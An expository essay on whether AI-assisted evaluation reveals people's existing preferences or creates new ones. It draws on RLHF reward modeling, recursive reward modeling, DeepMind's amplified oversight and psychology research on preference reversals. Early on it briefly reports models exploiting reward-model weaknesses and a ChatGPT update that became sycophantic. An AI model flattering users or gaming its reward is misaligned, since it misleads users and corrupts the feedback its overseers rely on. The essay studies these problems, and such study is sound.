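# Whether AI-assisted evaluation reveals preferences people already hold or creates new ones

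## Assisted evaluation and what it is supposed to measure

AI-assisted evaluation is the practice of judging an AI system's output with help from another AI system. Someone deciding which of two reports is better may first read a machine-written summary of each, a list of errors that a second model found, or a suggested answer. The person who judges is the evaluator, the system that helps is the assistant, and the recorded judgement is the verdict. Developers turned to the practice because AI systems now produce work too long or too technical for people to check without help at a reasonable cost. They use the verdicts to measure how good a model is and to train models to do what users want. Whether assisted verdicts are suitable for that training depends on how the training uses them.

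### From a choice to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a request. Second, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns one number predicting how highly people would rate it. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers from the reward model.

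*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real example. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The reward model receives the request, the two answers and which one won, but not whether the evaluator cared about accuracy, tone or the added caution. Evaluators may also rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so an indifferent evaluator has to lean one way. Lambert lists it as an open question whether pairwise choices capture preferences at all in the form developers intend.

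To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j*:

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is a positive number for the strength of item *i*, $r_i$ is its logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88 per cent. Training sets the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})$, which is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points higher and about 2.13 if it scores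 that answer two points lower.

Lambert explains the formula's assumption that each item has a latent strength, which nobody observes directly, and that choices are a noisy reflection of it. If an evaluator picks answer A on Monday and answer B on Tuesday, the change counts as noise around unchanged scores. The formula has no term for the circumstances of the choice. Liu and colleagues add that choices carry information only about differences between scores, since adding ten points to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

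Suppose the assistant's comments favour A and add *b* to A's lead for everyone who reads them. Evaluators then choose A with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B + b)$, and a reward model fitted to their verdicts will give A a lead of $r_A - r_B + b$. If the answers were originally level and *b* is one point, A wins 73 per cent of the time and comes out one point better. The assisted verdicts alone don't let us separate *b* from the original lead, or tell whether *b* is a distortion or the effect of evaluators noticing something in A that they would have cared about all along, had they seen it.

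Optimisation then magnifies whatever the reward model has absorbed. Developers look for a policy $\pi$, meaning a way of answering requests, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where *x* is the request, *y* the answer, and the subtracted term a penalty for straying from the model they started with, $\pi_{ref}$. The constant $\tau$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Liu and colleagues explain that without it the language model may drift away from its earlier behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The danger is a practical one. In May 2025 OpenAI published an account of a ChatGPT update that had made the model sycophantic, that is, too ready to flatter and agree. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the company concluded that this and several other changes, each of which had looked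 beneficial alone, may together have tipped the balance.

### Recursive reward modeling

All of this needs evaluators who can tell a good output from a bad one. The best-known proposal for cases where they cannot is DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which aims to build agents that behave as their users intend. This is difficult because, in the paper's words, the user "only has an implicit understanding of the task objective". People can often recognise a well-run errand or a good email without being able to write down the rule it satisfies. Reward modeling is meant to get round this by learning what to achieve from the user's feedback, while the agent learns how to achieve it.

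One of the programme's two assumptions is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". In support, Leike and colleagues point out that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning works well on other fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog, given enough labelled examples. But a photograph shows a cat or a dog before anyone labels it, and the labels are evidence of which. Intentions are comparable only if the user has them before the feedback begins.

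The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues grant that this can fail, for instance with yes-or-no questions, but they think it holds if the user asks for an explanation as well as an answer. Where it holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves.

People cannot judge some outcomes unaided, such as machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear. Recursive reward modeling is the proposed remedy. The user first trains an agent, $A_1$, by ordinary reward modeling on a task simple enough to judge alone. The user then judges the outputs of a more capable agent, $A_2$, with $A_1$'s help. These assisted judgments train a reward model, which is used to train $A_2$. In general, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user judge agent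 $A_k$. It may provide background information, summarize large amounts of data, interpret what is going on inside $A_k$, or solve a sub-problem for the user. The procedure works only if the helper's task is always simpler and narrower than the task of the agent being evaluated.

The main example is a user who wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Rewarding the agent is slow and expensive because somebody has to read and assess the whole book. So an assistant summarises the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. The user then judges the book using the assistant's reports.

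Suppose a user who likes fantasy asks for a fantasy novel, with little else in mind, and is shown two drafts. The assistant reports that draft A leaves two plot lines open and its heroine ends the book much as she began it, whereas draft B resolves every plot line and its heroine changes. The user picks B. If the assistant had only reported more spelling mistakes in A, it would have done little more than save the user some reading, because a misspelt word is misspelt whoever reads it. But some readers like open plot lines. The verdict "B is better than A" doesn't show whether this user minded them before the assistant brought them up, and the reward model will score tidy endings higher either way.

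Leike and colleagues acknowledge that as the recursion continues and *k* grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation, contributes at a higher level of abstraction, and leaves more details "to be filled in" by automated systems. They add the condition that the user has come to trust those systems to do the work competently. But competence at filling in a detail is easy to define only where the detail has a right answer.

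The same difficulty affects two other parts of the proposal. Leike and colleagues want the smaller tasks in an evaluation to cover every aspect of it, because an agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. One of their suggestions is that $A_2$ propose the division into tasks and $A_1$ point out what it omits. For the novel, this means AI systems list the criteria for judging it. A user with only an implicit grasp of the objective might recognise some criteria as what they had meant from the start and go along with others. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether one agent's mistakes grow in the training of the next. If the mistakes stay bounded, the argument for the whole chain would resemble a proof by induction, showing that the first agent is aligned with the user's intentions and that each agent passes this alignment on to its successor. But calling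 these mistakes assumes a correct verdict to compare them with.

Their comparison with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, shows how firm that supposition is. An agent that proposes a behaviour *x* for the user to check resembles the formula $\exists x\, \varphi(x)$, "there is an *x* that passes the test $\varphi$". With an assistant that contributes *y*, the formula becomes $\exists x \forall y\, \varphi(x,y)$. Their example is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which can be very hard to find but is quick to check. The test $\varphi$ stands for the user's judgement, and it is fixed. Help with checking a route does not change whether it visits every point exactly once. The comparison applies to the novel if the user's standard for novels stays equally fixed while they read the assistant's reports.

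### Assistance in the laboratories

Leike and colleagues proposed a research direction without guaranteeing that it would succeed. Laboratories have since put parts of it into use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, called "amplified oversight". Its tools include critiques, in which a model points out faults in an output to help a human rater judge it, and debate, in which two copies of a model attack each other's answers before a human judge. The paper gives the example of a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Once a second model has picked out a few suspect lines, a person can quickly decide whether those lines are a flaw "relative to the original human intent for the contract".

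Elsewhere, the same paper uses a different standard. Amplified oversight aims for feedback as good as the person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. For the contract, the two standards probably agree, because the clients knew what they wanted from the deal before any model drafted a clause. But unlimited reflection may also lead someone to want something new, and feedback that met this standard would then depart from their original intent. This is much more likely with the novel than with the contract.

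Software is closer to the contract example. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI uses a model to review code because AI systems write more of it than people can thoroughly check. In a presentation of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80 per cent of developers' reactions were positive. These reactions show that developers find the reviews useful, and developers can usually check whether a reported bug was real by running the code.

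Assistance for paid evaluators comes in more varied forms. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences and varied what the assistant showed them: search results, selected quotations, the model's reasoning, its suggested label, and its confidence in that label. The more leading kinds of help, with labels and confidence scores, made people rely too much on the assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave some raters three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. For other raters, the model split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so the raters mostly reviewed answers instead of supplying them, which is close to what Leike and colleagues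 had predicted. Both teams used tasks with reference answers, so they could tell when a rater was wrong.

Preference data rarely come with such answers, and the assistant's part can then be larger. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting data for Skywork AI's reward models. For each pair of answers, a language model wrote the "desired attributes" that users would look for and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Annotators edited and verified this material and gave the final judgement. They could consult search engines and other AI models but not leave the labelling wholly to a model, and the team counts the result as human annotation. Verdicts from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the AI-written attributes and guidelines the score reached 72.1,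 and with the full protocol, including outside tools, it reached 74.2. This is good evidence that the help improved the data as measured by the benchmarks. But benchmarks compare a reward model with labels that others fixed beforehand, so an assistant that drew annotators towards the standard behind those labels would raise the score whether or not the annotators already held that standard.

Developers also train models using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader, often itself a model, uses to score each answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, and describes generators that write a new rubric for each request. For the novel, the criteria might be plot, grammar, character and prose. Someone or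 something must then decide how much each counts, for example that plot counts four times as much as grammar, and a user who has never weighed the two against each other is unlikely to have a ratio in mind.

Tasks of this sort have been the hardest to make progress on. Jan Leike, the lead author of the 2018 paper and now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that a model grades the transcripts in the company's automated safety audits. Leike also reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although Anthropic's research on assisted oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which labels exist do not benefit from reasoning. Another possibility, which Leike does not discuss, is that on some fuzzy tasks people have no settled preference for the labels to record.

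When a person judges an AI system's output with an AI system's help, the judgment may reflect a preference the person already had or one that the help created. Suppose a reader chooses story draft B over draft A after an assistant points out loose ends in A's plot. The reader may have wanted a finished plot all along and needed the assistant only to find out which draft had one, or may have started wanting one when the assistant mentioned the loose ends. Training treats the two cases alike, but the argument for assisted feedback depends on the first being the usual one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) named helping people to evaluate AI as one of its methods and gave the goal as AI that would "follow human intent". The claim at issue is that assisted judgments measure that intent, meaning what the user wanted.

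## Held, dormant and constructed preferences

The reader who picked draft B after hearing about draft A's loose ends could have wanted a finished plot all along in at least two ways. They might have been able to say so before opening either draft, or they might never have thought about plots but still be the sort of reader whom loose ends annoy.

A held preference is one that a person has before being asked and can report. Someone who drinks tea every morning and dislikes coffee already knows which to choose when a waiter offers both. A person has a dormant preference when they are already disposed to like or dislike something but do not yet know it. Sugar in its packet is soluble because it would dissolve if stirred into water, and in the same sense a person may like a fruit they have never tasted. A constructed preference is one that the person forms while judging, from whatever considerations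 are at hand. Someone with no preference on a matter may still answer, and researchers call that answer a non-attitude.

"Held" and "dormant" describe what was in place before a person was asked, while "constructed" describes how the person reached an answer. A person can therefore construct a preference from dormant dispositions, and much of the disagreement among psychologists comes from this overlap.

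A verdict also involves beliefs, criteria and intentions, which are easy to confuse with preferences. The reader's belief that draft A leaves two plot lines open is true or false, and anyone can check it against the text. The rule that a good novel ties up its plot is a criterion. It applies to novels the reader has never seen, but the reader can't use it to rank two drafts without beliefs about how each one ends, and if several criteria conflict the reader has to weigh them. An intention is a commitment to get or do something, such as the reader's plan, when typing the request, to get a fantasy novel for a long journey. People can prefer things they never intended to ask for. For example, a diner who ordered soup may prefer the fish on the next table. User intent is close to an intention formed at the time of the request, whereas the verdict "B is better than A" records a preference between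 two drafts the user had not seen when they asked.

### Three umpires

In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old baseball story to compare views of what a value is. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a review of research on choice, opens with the same story. Three umpires explain how they call pitches. One calls them as they appear, another calls them as they are, and the last says that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

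Tversky and Thaler match each of three umpires with a view of people's values. On the first view, people have values much as they have a body temperature, and they perceive and report them as well as they can, perhaps with bias. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people commonly construct their values during elicitation. The Bradley-Terry model, which assumes latent strengths, fits the first view.

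Tversky and Thaler thought the research best fitted the view that people construct their preferences. Slovic agrees, chiefly because people often rank the same options one way when they choose between them and another way when they price each one. His claim concerns options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. When people face these, they lean on the most prominent attribute, disregard what the options have in common, or bring in a new attribute to strengthen the case for one of them, rather than reading their preferences off a "master list". Slovic's account fits a novel written to order much better than a ten-line program that sorts a list.

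If people construct their values while answering questions, the questioner helps construct them. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew this conclusion in 1993 about surveys that ask what people would pay for environmental improvements. They argued that survey designers should work as architects who help people build "a defensible expression of value", since there may be no existing value to uncover. The philosopher MacLean, in an unpublished paper that Slovic discusses, applied the idea to medicine, arguing that a doctor who informs a patient and sets out the options helps construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An AI assistant that sets out the merits of two answers does much the same for an evaluator.

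Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, write that people "cannot know what they want in all possible situations" and must build specific preferences from more basic values. A basic value is general, like a concern for animals or a dislike of waste. An articulated value is a settled position on a particular question. Someone may care about both animal welfare and cheap food without having settled how much more they would pay for eggs so that hens could have more room. Baruch Fischhoff asked in the title of a 1991 article on eliciting values, "Is there anything there?" If people work from basic values, there usually is, but often it is not yet an answer to the researcher's question.

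Weber and Johnson suggest in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that a preference results from a series of queries to memory. Someone asked to pick one of three CDs first recalls what they like about each, while someone asked to reject one first recalls what they dislike. What they recall early makes competing memories harder to reach, so the order of the queries affects the preference. On this account, people build preferences from existing memories, so their preferences are neither fixed nor created from nothing each time. The account also covers held preferences, because reporting one means retrieving it, and retrieval can change what a person remembers. In studies that Weber and Johnson review, asking people a single question about whether they meant to buy a computer raised their purchases by about a third several months later.

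### The dispute of 2008

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, argued that consumer choice is inherently constructive. People can process only so much information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and build them with whatever strategy suits the task. A decade later the psychologist Itamar Simonson, who had produced some of the best-known evidence for this view, objected that researchers had taken it too far. An experience with a pillow prompted the objection. Simonson had liked it immediately, despite having been content to sleep without it.

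Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction often plays an important role in preferences but disputes what the evidence for it shows. People find it hard to judge an attribute on its own or to say how much of one attribute they would give up for another, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Few shoppers know whether 850 watts is a lot for a microwave oven, but anyone can see that it is more than 700. If researchers change the other oven on offer and the shopper's choice changes, they have shown that the shopper cannot evaluate watts, but the shopper may still have firm tastes about the oven's food. Simonson adds that researchers drew sweeping conclusions from some key demonstrations that used rather unusual tasks.

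Simonson holds that people have inherent preferences as well as constructed ones. Inherent preferences are stable dispositions that context does not determine, and they may concern things that do not yet exist. They have the most influence when reference points are less salient, especially when a person experiences the thing itself. A *dormant preference* is an inherent preference that the person is not yet aware of.

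This defence of stable preferences applies only weakly to judgments people make from summaries. A user who judges a novel from an assistant's reports has many reference points but little or no experience of the book. By Simonson's own account, inherent preferences matter least under these conditions.

Bettman, Luce and Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that the existing literature already dealt with stability. They argued that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction, because a person who builds a preference from the same considerations every time will arrive at the same one. They also found the notion of an "inherent" preference unclear and thought research should ask which conditions make preferences stable. Their strongest objection is that construction can influence how much people enjoy a thing, as well as what they predict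 they will enjoy. If so, enjoyment is not a neutral test of whether a preference already existed. A reader who has heard about a draft's loose ends may notice them more and enjoy the book less, but this would not prove that loose ends had always bothered them.

In the rejoinder, *Regarding inherent preferences*, Simonson tried to define dormant preferences more precisely. He argued that how much a person will like licorice, chili peppers or the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive remote, is already largely determined before they first try it, although context may mask the disposition. A dormant preference is neither conscious nor unconscious, and it is not an attitude stored in the mind. It can change while dormant, because the components that determine it change. This partly answers the charge that the notion is unclear, because it makes a dormant preference a fact about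 how a person would respond, which does not require a hidden ranking in their head. The answer works better for licorice, where the response follows quickly and depends heavily on the senses, than for a novel, where a reader's response takes hours to form and depends on what they attend to.

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agree with Simonson that stable dispositions matter, but think they are more general. They argue that people have dispositions towards "meta-attributes" such as comfort, speed or pleasure. A buyer who has never seen the Wii has no preference for its remote, but may have a strong disposition towards lifelike games. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed towards sweet things, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. People form a preference for a particular product, or for a particular level of some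 feature, only when they see the options, and this step is the most open to influence.

They also point out that many demonstrations of constructed preferences depend on people already having some preference. In the well-known decoy effect, adding an option that is plainly worse than option A, but not plainly worse than option B, makes people more likely to choose A. The decoy works only if people recognise it as worse than A, so they must already know whether they want more or less of each attribute involved. Such experiments show that how people trade one attribute off against another can be shifted, but not that people come to the choice with no preferences.

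For a formal statement Kivetz and colleagues turn to a model that Tversky and Simonson published in 1993:

$$V(x,S) = v(x) + \theta\, g(x,S)$$

Here $V(x,S)$ is the value a person puts on option *x* when choosing from the set *S*, $v(x)$ is the part that does not depend on context, $g(x,S)$ is the part that does, and $\theta$ is the weight of context. The person prefers A to B when

$$v(A) - v(B) + \theta\,[\,g(A,S) - g(B,S)\,] > 0$$

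The model helps divide the lead *b* that an assistant's comments might add to answer A. Suppose *S* includes the comments as well as the options. If the comments only shift attention between facts the evaluator already knew, *b* is the contextual term, $\theta\,[g(A,S) - g(B,S)]$. If they correct a false belief about A, some or all of *b* belongs in $v(A)$, because the evaluator had been valuing a different answer from the one on the screen.

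Kivetz and colleagues admit that researchers cannot easily test whether a choice came from a disposition or from construction. Simonson's delight in the pillow might have come from a dormant preference, or from something in the shop that even an expert on such effects missed. They also warn that a preference may look stable only because the person constructs it afresh in the same context each time. This warning applies to evaluators who always work with the same assistant. If the assistant comments on plot in every report, their verdicts may stay consistent for months even if none of them cared about plot beforehand. Context can also have lasting effects by changing how dispositions develop, so the evaluators might eventually care about plot even without an assistant.

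### How experience makes preferences stable

Part of the disagreement disappears if people construct preferences when they are new to something and settle them later. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, compare two parents buying a pushchair. A first-time parent notices that some are heavier than others but cannot tell whether a heavy one will be more stable or just harder to carry upstairs. A parent who has owned a heavy one wants a light one and considers nothing else. The constructive view describes the first-time parent well, while the economists' assumption that preferences already exist describes the experienced one.

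Hoeffler and Ariely studied how preferences form from the beginning by using unpleasant noises, a subject in which nobody had any experience. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points, worth money, that a listener earned for sitting through them. In the first 20 trials, some of the 84 students only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others chose between pairs of noises. One group's pairs always contained a plainly worse option, and another group's involved real trade-offs. Next, everyone made 45 choices among ten new noises and then rated all ten. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated the chosen noise below the alternative.

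The total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups, but over the 45 choices violations declined significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely infer that this group's preferences had settled earliest. This is plausible, but the evidence is only suggestive because the totals did not differ significantly. The result for confidence is firmer. Students who had started with easy choices were no more consistent than those who had faced hard ones, but they felt more certain of their preferences, apparently because the easy choices had persuaded them that they knew what they liked.

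A later experiment used more ordinary goods. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens in the study. Their choices went against their own final ratings 60 per cent of the time in the first half and 49 per cent in the second, and they decided faster as they went on. Random choices would go against the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students began only a little better than chance. In a third experiment, with 182 students, choosing between two products narrowed the range of importance that participants thought each attribute could have. This effect was only marginally significant, and the students were estimating the average student's preferences, not their own.

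These experiments measure whether people's preferences become stable, not whether people already held them. The microwave study uses people's final ratings as its standard, but the dozen choices they made beforehand might have shaped those ratings. Hoeffler and Ariely say that repeated choice may either reduce the need to construct preferences or make people construct them more consistently. They also describe learning in which the preference itself changes. Many people dislike their first beer, begin with light and sweet ones, and later prefer bitter ones. Their early distaste was as real as their later enjoyment, and it would be odd to insist that they had liked bitter beer from the start.

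### Two senses of "reveal"

The claim that assisted evaluation reveals preferences can mean two things. In the strict sense, the person already held the preference, and the evaluation only brings it out. In the weak sense, the person forms the preference during the evaluation, but their existing dispositions and the facts about the options already determined what it would be.

Tversky and Simonson's formula makes the weak sense precise. Suppose a person's stable values favour A over B by two points, and the way the options are presented can shift the difference by at most one. The person will choose A under any presentation, so even a verdict formed a second ago reveals a disposition. If the stable values instead favour A by half a point, some presentations will produce a verdict for A and others a verdict for B. A verdict for A would then agree with the person's dispositions, but those dispositions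 did not determine it.

Applying this test requires specifying a time and a range of presentations. The time matters because dispositions change, as the beer drinker's did. Only accurate presentations should count, because a sufficiently dishonest description could reverse almost any verdict. Accurate presentations can still vary widely, since an assistant can choose which truths to report.

Someone tasting an unfamiliar dish holds no preference about it, so their verdict cannot reveal one in the strict sense. If they strongly dislike bitterness and the dish is very bitter, their dislike of it was settled before they tasted it, and the verdict reveals it in the weak sense. Bettman, Luce and Payne's point about experience limits the weak sense to strong dispositions. If the dish is mild, what the cook says about it may be enough to determine whether the diner enjoys it.

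A reader who ranks five novels in a genre they have never read is making ten pairwise comparisons. Their basic values, perhaps a love of jokes and a horror of cruelty, may settle the comparisons that involve the funniest or cruellest book. They may have no settled view on the others, such as how much an inventive world should count against flat dialogue, if they have never had to trade one for the other. The reader will still produce a complete ranking. Some of its comparisons will reveal existing dispositions and others will be constructed during the task, but the ranking doesn't show which are which.

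The clearest case of a held preference seems to be a programmer who knows exactly what a piece of code must do but misses a bug and approves it. When an assistant points out the bug, the programmer rejects the code. In the strict sense of "reveal", the assistant has not revealed a preference, because the programmer's earlier verdict was the opposite. The strict sense would therefore exclude the most useful thing an assistant does. In the weak sense, the assistant has revealed a preference, because the programmer's existing criterion and the bug already in the code together determined the verdict. The assistant changed the programmer's belief about the code but not the preference for working code. The case is less clear only if the bug is trivial and the alternative is correct but slow, because the programmer may never have decided how much speed matters.

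The hardest case is a person who learns a new word from the assistant and says it names what they had always felt. For example, an assistant calls a passage "overwritten", and a reader who had been only vaguely uneasy about it says at once that this was the trouble. The word may have let the reader describe a preference they already had. Or it may have taught them to group together ornate sentences that had bothered them, ones that had not, and ones they had enjoyed, and to dislike them all from then on. The reader's sincerity doesn't settle which happened, because people are poor judges of where their preferences come from. In a supermarket experiment that Weber and Johnson describe, French wine sold better on days when the shop played French music, and German wine on days when it played German music, but most of the customers denied that the music had affected them. Confidence isn't much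 help either, given the students who became surer of their preferences after easy choices without becoming more consistent. Better evidence would be something the reader did before learning the word, such as habitually giving up on books written in that style.

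## Preference reversals and the test of invariance

Researchers seldom have a record of a person's earlier habits, but they can ask about the same two options in two different ways and compare the answers. Someone who is only reporting a ranking they already hold should give answers that agree. Psychologists call this requirement invariance, and Slovic distinguishes two forms of it. Description invariance requires a preference to stay the same when the same options are described differently, as when a surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation instead of saying that 10 per cent die. Procedure invariance requires it to stay the same when the method of asking changes, for example from choosing between two options to pricing each.

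A fixed preference order requires that a person's preference between two options stay the same when the options are described differently or the question takes a different form. Economists assume that such an order is complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They represent the order by a function $u$ that depends only on the option and gives preferred options higher numbers. If a new description or form of question turned a preference for A into a preference for B, $u(A)$ would have to be both greater and smaller than $u(B)$, which is impossible. A reward model likewise learns to assign one number to each answer to a request.

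Economists assume that preferences, like weights, keep the same order whichever method is used to measure them. A pan balance shows which of two stones is heavier, a sliding scale gives a figure for each stone separately, and both put the stones in the same order. There is one legitimate exception for preferences. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, notes that people may care about the procedure itself, in which case it belongs among the things they are ranking. For example, a person who hates haggling may reasonably accept a lower price from a buyer who does not haggle.

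### The Las Vegas bets

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Slovic and Lichtenstein reported three experiments designed to make people's choices between bets disagree with the prices they put on them. They had noticed earlier that choices depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while prices depended mainly on the sums at stake. So they paired a bet offering a high chance of a modest prize (H) with one offering a low chance of a large prize (L).

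They later repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with gamblers who bet their own money. In one pair, H gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. L gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. The average value of each bet, over many plays, is

$$E(H) = \tfrac{11}{12}(12) - \tfrac{1}{12}(24) = 11 - 2 = 9$$

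$$E(L) = \tfrac{2}{12}(79) - \tfrac{10}{12}(5) = \tfrac{158 - 50}{12} = 9$$

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, at 25 cents a chip. The gamblers first chose between them and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, yet about 88 per cent put a higher price on L, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen H. A gambler's choice was therefore almost useless for predicting which bet they would price higher.

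Carelessness cannot easily explain this, because it should produce contradictions in both directions. Braga reports figures from one of the 1971 experiments, in which participants stated selling prices for imaginary bets. They chose H but priced L higher in 42.5 per cent of responses, and chose L but priced H higher in only 3.1 per cent. But Braga cautions that some models of a rational person whose decisions contain a random element also produce patterns that look systematic, so it was still unclear how much of the effect randomness could explain.

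### What a reversal implies

Write $C_H$ and $C_L$ for the prices a person puts on the two bets, $\succ$ for "is preferred to" and $\sim$ for "is exactly as good as". A preference reversal combines two answers: $H \succ L$ and $C_L > C_H$. If procedure invariance holds, the price of a bet is the sum of money that the person would find exactly as good as the bet in a direct choice, so $C_H \sim H$ and $C_L \sim L$. Since people prefer more money to less, it follows that

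$$C_H \sim H \succ L \sim C_L \succ C_H$$

The chain begins and ends at $C_H$, so a person with transitive preferences would have to prefer a sum of money to itself. Either the preferences are not transitive, or procedure invariance fails, or both.

Suppose a gambler prices bet H at 8 chips and bet L at 14 but chooses H over L. If the gambler would trade on these answers, an experimenter can sell the gambler L for 14 chips, swap it for H, and buy H back for 8. The gambler has lost 6 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Slovic reports that some participants kept to their answers and could be turned into "money pumps".

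Some economists tried to explain preference reversals without giving up transitivity or invariance. To get honest prices, experimenters often tell participants that they will draw a random offer and buy the bet at that offer if it reaches the stated price. A participant who misstates the bet's value therefore risks missing a good offer or selling for too little. But the argument that an honest price is best relies on the independence axiom, which holds that a part common to two gambles should not affect which one a person prefers. Someone who violates that axiom could have transitive preferences and still state a price that differs from the bet's value to them.

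In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a way to locate the failure. They also asked participants to choose between each bet and a sum of cash, X. They examined the cases in which X fell between the two prices, as 11 chips would for the gambler who priced H at 8 and L at 14. Participants in these cases had all chosen H over L, so their choices between X and each bet could form four patterns.

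| X against L | X against H | Order implied by the choices | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | X | None, since the choices form a circle | Intransitive preferences |
| X | X | X, then H, then L | Price of L too high |
| L | H | H, then L, then X | Price of H too low |
| X | H | H, then X, then L | Both prices wrong |

In the second row, for example, the gambler says L is worth 14 chips but takes 11 chips over L. The gambler's choices are consistent with one another but not with that price.

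Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50 per cent. Only 10 per cent of these reversals were intransitive, and the rest violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of L alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the patterns. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions in the same year with a somewhat different method.

This is partly encouraging for training on pairwise verdicts, because if people's choices mostly form a consistent order, a reward model has an order to learn. But "too high" here only means higher than the person's choices imply. Slovic stresses that the labels do not make choice the true preference and price the biased one. An analyst who started from the prices could equally say that people choose L too seldom.

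### Why the question changes the answer

The compatibility hypothesis, that an attribute gains weight when it is on the same scale as the response, explains the high prices for L. A price is a sum of money, so a person asked for one starts with the prize and adjusts downwards for the risk. The adjustment is usually too small, because the question draws attention to the money and translating a probability into money takes effort. L, with its large prize and low probability, needs a larger adjustment than H, so its price is inflated more.

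Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing some of the cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a week's free entry to local cinemas or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41 per cent to 24 per cent. In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) found fewer reversals when people stated the value of a bet as a probability than when they stated it in money. Schkade and Johnson tracked what participants looked at on a screen. Those who reversed their preferences spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not showed little difference.

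Preference reversals also occur without gambles. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered participants $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time but priced the later one higher 75 per cent of the time. This counts against an explanation that relies only on the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.

A second hypothesis concerns the difference between choosing and matching. In matching, a person adjusts one option until it is as good as another. Pricing a bet is a kind of matching, because the person looks for a sum of money that is as good as the bet. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) told participants that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year and described two safety programmes. Programme X would reduce the number to 500 for 55 million dollars a year, and Programme Y would reduce it to 570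 for 12 million. Sixty-seven per cent chose X.

Other groups received the same problem with one figure missing, and had to supply the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Suppose the cost of X is missing and a participant writes 40 million. Since X actually costs 55 million, this person should choose Y. When the researchers inferred everyone's choice this way, only 4 per cent favoured X.

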